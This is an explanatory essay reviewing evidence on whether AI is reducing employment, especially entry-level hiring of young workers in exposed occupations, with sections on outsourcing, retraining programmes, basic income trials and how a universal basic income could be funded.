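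Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (revised November 2026), divide recent advances in AI into three stages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use at work around March 2023. Models that reason through a problem before answering followed in January 2025, and agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, in January 2026. AI now does well at coding, customer support, writing and routine analysis, work that employers have often given to their newest staff. Most of the evidence on jobs comes from the chatbot years, and only the latest months reflect agents.

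### The official figures

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The fall was too small to be statistically significant, which requires a monthly change of about 122,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But hiring had been slow for a while, which is bad for anyone looking for a first job. The economist Heather Long, quoted by Rainey, described the country as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

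The unemployment rate normally counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. In October 2026, 7.1 million Americans met that test, and another 6.0 million wanted a job but did not meet it. The rate would therefore miss members of Harari's useless class who had given up looking. The share of the adult population in work is a better check because it is measured against all adults, whether or not they are looking for a job. It was 59.3 percent in October 2026 and about 60 percent in October 2017, and an ageing population could account for a difference that small.

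### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest losses are among people just starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, scored by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up.

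Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left the exposed occupations with 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of those they already employed. In these data, the people who struggle are job seekers in their early twenties rather than established workers like Harari's 40-year-old insurance agent.

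Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education of each occupation's workers, and some of the differences between occupations date back to the pandemic. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which has few very small firms, than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it themselves.

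Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares industries state by state and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth with the most exposure to AI fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Changes in interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped almost at once, which somewhat weakens the AI explanation, because few firms can have reorganised their work around chatbots by early 2023. Employers may have been responding to what they expected AI to do, or to something else that changed at the end of 2022.

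Dominski and colleagues used the government's monthly household survey and measured exposure differently. For each stage of AI, they had language models rate how much of a task's time AI could save, how much of the task it could finish alone and how much of it a person could still do better. They combined these ratings into a score out of 100 and compared occupations by how much the score had risen. An extra 12-point rise, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job, was associated with about 8 percent fewer workers under 30 over three years. This pattern did not appear from 2017 to 2022, and total employment in the exposed occupations did not fall significantly.

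Most of the decline was among young people without a degree, in office work and especially customer service, while technical occupations contributed little. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. This is surprising after so much talk about unemployed graduates and programmers. It fits Harari's worry in 2018 that unskilled workers would lack the expertise for the new jobs much better than it fits a general loss of work.

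### Why other studies find little or nothing

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about whether they and their workplaces had adopted chatbots. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared the earnings and hours of adopters and non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the difference was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

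Employment of young Danes in occupations exposed to AI had fallen, as in the United States, but it had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI had been replacing junior workers, employment should have fallen faster at the workplaces that encouraged it. The comparison could miss some effects, such as a firm without AI losing customers to a rival that uses it and then stopping hiring. Even so, it is the best evidence that something other than AI explains much of the early decline.

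Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, tracked all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. Employment of young software developers fell in relative terms, but employment of young workers across all the most exposed occupations did not. The estimate for this wider group is imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from a relative loss of about 2 percent to a gain of nearly 7 percent. The true uncertainty is greater because employment trends in the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT.

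Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the American analysis on the Finnish population and found no systematic displacement. Facius and Iacono, in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no robust evidence of displacement in Norway up to March 2025. Sweden looks more like the United States. Hernæs and Kostøl note that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations there had fallen by 5.5 percent by the first half of 2025, though higher interest rates may explain part of that.

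| Study | Country | Who | Data end | Employment in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US | Ages 22–25 | June 2026 | 19% short of keeping pace |
| *You're (not) Hired* | US | Ages 22–24 | Mid-2025 | Down 12% |
| Dominski and colleagues | US | Under 30 | June 2026 | Down about 8% per 12 points of exposure |
| Hernæs and Kostøl | Norway | Ages 21–30 | February 2026 | No clear gap |
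| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | Adopters and non-adopters | December 2024 | No difference |

Some of the disagreement comes from which ages are grouped together. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 40 percent of workers aged 21 to 30, and their employment falls by 10 percent while everyone else's stays the same, employment in the wider group falls by only 4 percent. A drop that small is easy to miss in noisy data.

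The period a study covers also affects its results. The Danish records end before reasoning models came into wide use. In the American household survey, the estimated decline is 3 to 5 percent for three-year periods ending in 2025 and about 8 percent for those ending in 2026.

The choice of exposure measure can also change the result. A score based on what AI could speed up groups jobs that AI might take over with jobs it makes more productive. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked occupations by how often people hand whole tasks to AI, the most exposed occupations did begin to fall behind among the youngest Norwegians in the second half of 2025. The estimates are not statistically significant, but they point the same way as the American ones.

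Differences between countries are harder to explain. Norway's strong job protections might delay job losses, but Denmark makes hiring and firing about as easy as the United States does. Labour law alone therefore cannot explain why outcomes for Danish adopters resemble those for non-adopters.

The American decline is real and growing. AI plausibly contributes to it, but naming a single cause would be too strong.

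### What low unemployment can and cannot settle

A decline of this kind barely affects the national unemployment rate. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs in the exposed occupations, so losing 8 percent of them reduces employment there by about 2 percent. Many of those affected also never become officially unemployed. Someone who stays in college another year because nobody is hiring, for example, is not counted. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, trace the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job.

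Harari's forecast also has decades left to run, because he gave 2050 as the date for a possible useless class. He did not claim that mass joblessness was imminent, so unemployment of 4 percent in 2026 does not refute his forecast. The losses among young workers do not confirm it either, since employers have cut back on beginners before and hired them again later. A lasting fall in employment among experienced workers, with no matching growth in other occupations, would be stronger evidence for it, but none of these studies has found that.

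### Call centres and outsourced software

American and Nordic records do not include the employees of foreign suppliers, so they cannot show losses in poorer countries, such as those Harari feared for call-centre staff in Bangalore.

The outsourcing industry reported growth for most of the period. In the Philippines, which handles calls and office work for companies around the world, the trade association IBPAP counted about 1.15 million jobs in 2016 and 1.82 million in 2024. The industry might have grown faster without AI, and these figures end before AI agents came into wide use. Software firms have looked less secure. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the reason.

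The decline in customer service jobs for young Americans benefits Filipino workers if companies are moving the work abroad, but workers in both countries lose out if software is answering the calls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their results broadly held when they considered outsourcing, which makes software somewhat more likely to be the cause, but only employment records from the countries that take on outsourced work could settle the question.

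### Retraining

Harari's call for lifelong learning depends on how well retraining works. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied this in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) by looking at Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that offered training and longer unemployment benefits to people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition.

People who choose to retrain may be more determined than those who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Hyman avoided this problem by using the fact that applications went to government investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved many more than others. Whether a borderline applicant got help was therefore largely a matter of luck, so those who got it could be compared with those who didn't.

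Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained, but they no longer earned more per year. That timing is close to Harari's example of the insurance agent, who has to start again after a decade. The result is more encouraging than his essay, though, because the first round of retraining clearly paid off.

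These workers had lost their jobs to imports, however, and other parts of the economy still needed people. The results don't show what retraining would achieve if AI could also do the new jobs. The programme is now closed to newly displaced workers because Congress let its authorisation lapse in 2022.

AI may make some career changes easier. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, often into IT support or office work, which do not require formal credentials. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed workers. Chatbots may have given them expertise that would otherwise have taken years to acquire, or ambitious people may simply be quicker both to try new tools and to change jobs.

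The fall in entry-level hiring is a harder problem for lifelong learning. Beginners learn much of a job by doing its simpler tasks, which are the ones AI can most easily take over. A college accounting course cannot easily replace two years of checking invoices beside an experienced accountant.

### Basic income trials

Finland's basic income trial ran through 2017 and 2018. Kela, the national benefits agency, randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 and paid them €560 a month, even if they found work. Everyone else in the same position, about 173,000 people, served as the comparison group.

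In the first year the payment made almost no difference to employment. From November 2017 to October 2018, recipients worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the comparison group. Part of that difference may come from stricter benefit rules that the government introduced in 2018, which affected the two groups unequally. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain, but most of the people Kela contacted for its survey did not answer.

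The German trial paid more and lasted longer. From June 2021 to May 2024, 122 people received €1,200 a month, and researchers compared them with 1,580 people who did not receive the payments. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middling incomes. According to results published in 2025, recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group. They were more satisfied with their lives, saved a large part of the money and were more likely to change jobs or take further training.

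Growiec and colleagues, reviewing the wider evidence, also report that trials generally find little reduction in work and some improvement in well-being. This is useful evidence against the fear that people stop working as soon as they get free money, but much weaker evidence about a permanent UBI.

A person who knows that the payments will end in three years has good reason to keep a job, while someone with a guaranteed income for life might retire early or never start a career. A trial with 122 recipients spread across the country also cannot change wages or rents. If every cleaner in Germany had another €1,200 a month, employers might have to pay more to keep them, and landlords might charge more.

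The biggest omission from the trials is the tax needed to fund a basic income. Private donors paid for the German trial, so recipients got the money without paying for anyone else's. Giving €1,200 a month to all 83 million people in Germany would cost about €1.2 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the country's economic output. Many workers would pay at least as much in extra tax as they received, and higher tax on each additional euro of wages would give them a reason to work less.

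The basic income trials also took place in economies with plenty of jobs. Finland's trial tested whether unemployed people would take work if they could keep their benefits. Harari was asking what people would live on, and what they would do all day, if there were no work for them.

### Paying for a permanent scheme

No country has a permanent UBI to study, but a small example based on Growiec and colleagues' argument shows how much a UBI's effect on inequality depends on whether the people taxed to pay for it can avoid the tax. Suppose AI does all the work in a country with two residents, one who earns $100,000 from capital and one who earns nothing. The government taxes capital income at 40 percent and splits the $40,000 equally. The owner ends up with $80,000 and the other resident with $20,000, reducing the gap between them from $100,000 to $60,000.

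If the owner moves half the capital to a country that does not tax it, the same tax raises only $20,000, each resident receives $10,000, and the gap is $80,000. A higher rate would raise more from the capital that stayed but would give the owner more reason to move the rest. This risk is a reason for the international coordination that Growiec and colleagues think a UBI would probably need. Citing Harari, they write that the UBI itself would have to be global in a world where machines could do all work.

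They also consider universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital instead of a fixed payment. Payments would grow automatically with capital income, and the scheme might avoid the need for very high taxes. It would have to bar people from selling their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Companies would still have a reason to move to countries without such a scheme. One proposal deals with this by basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owes. That would protect a rich country's fund, but a poor country whose people buy little from AI companies would collect little from them.
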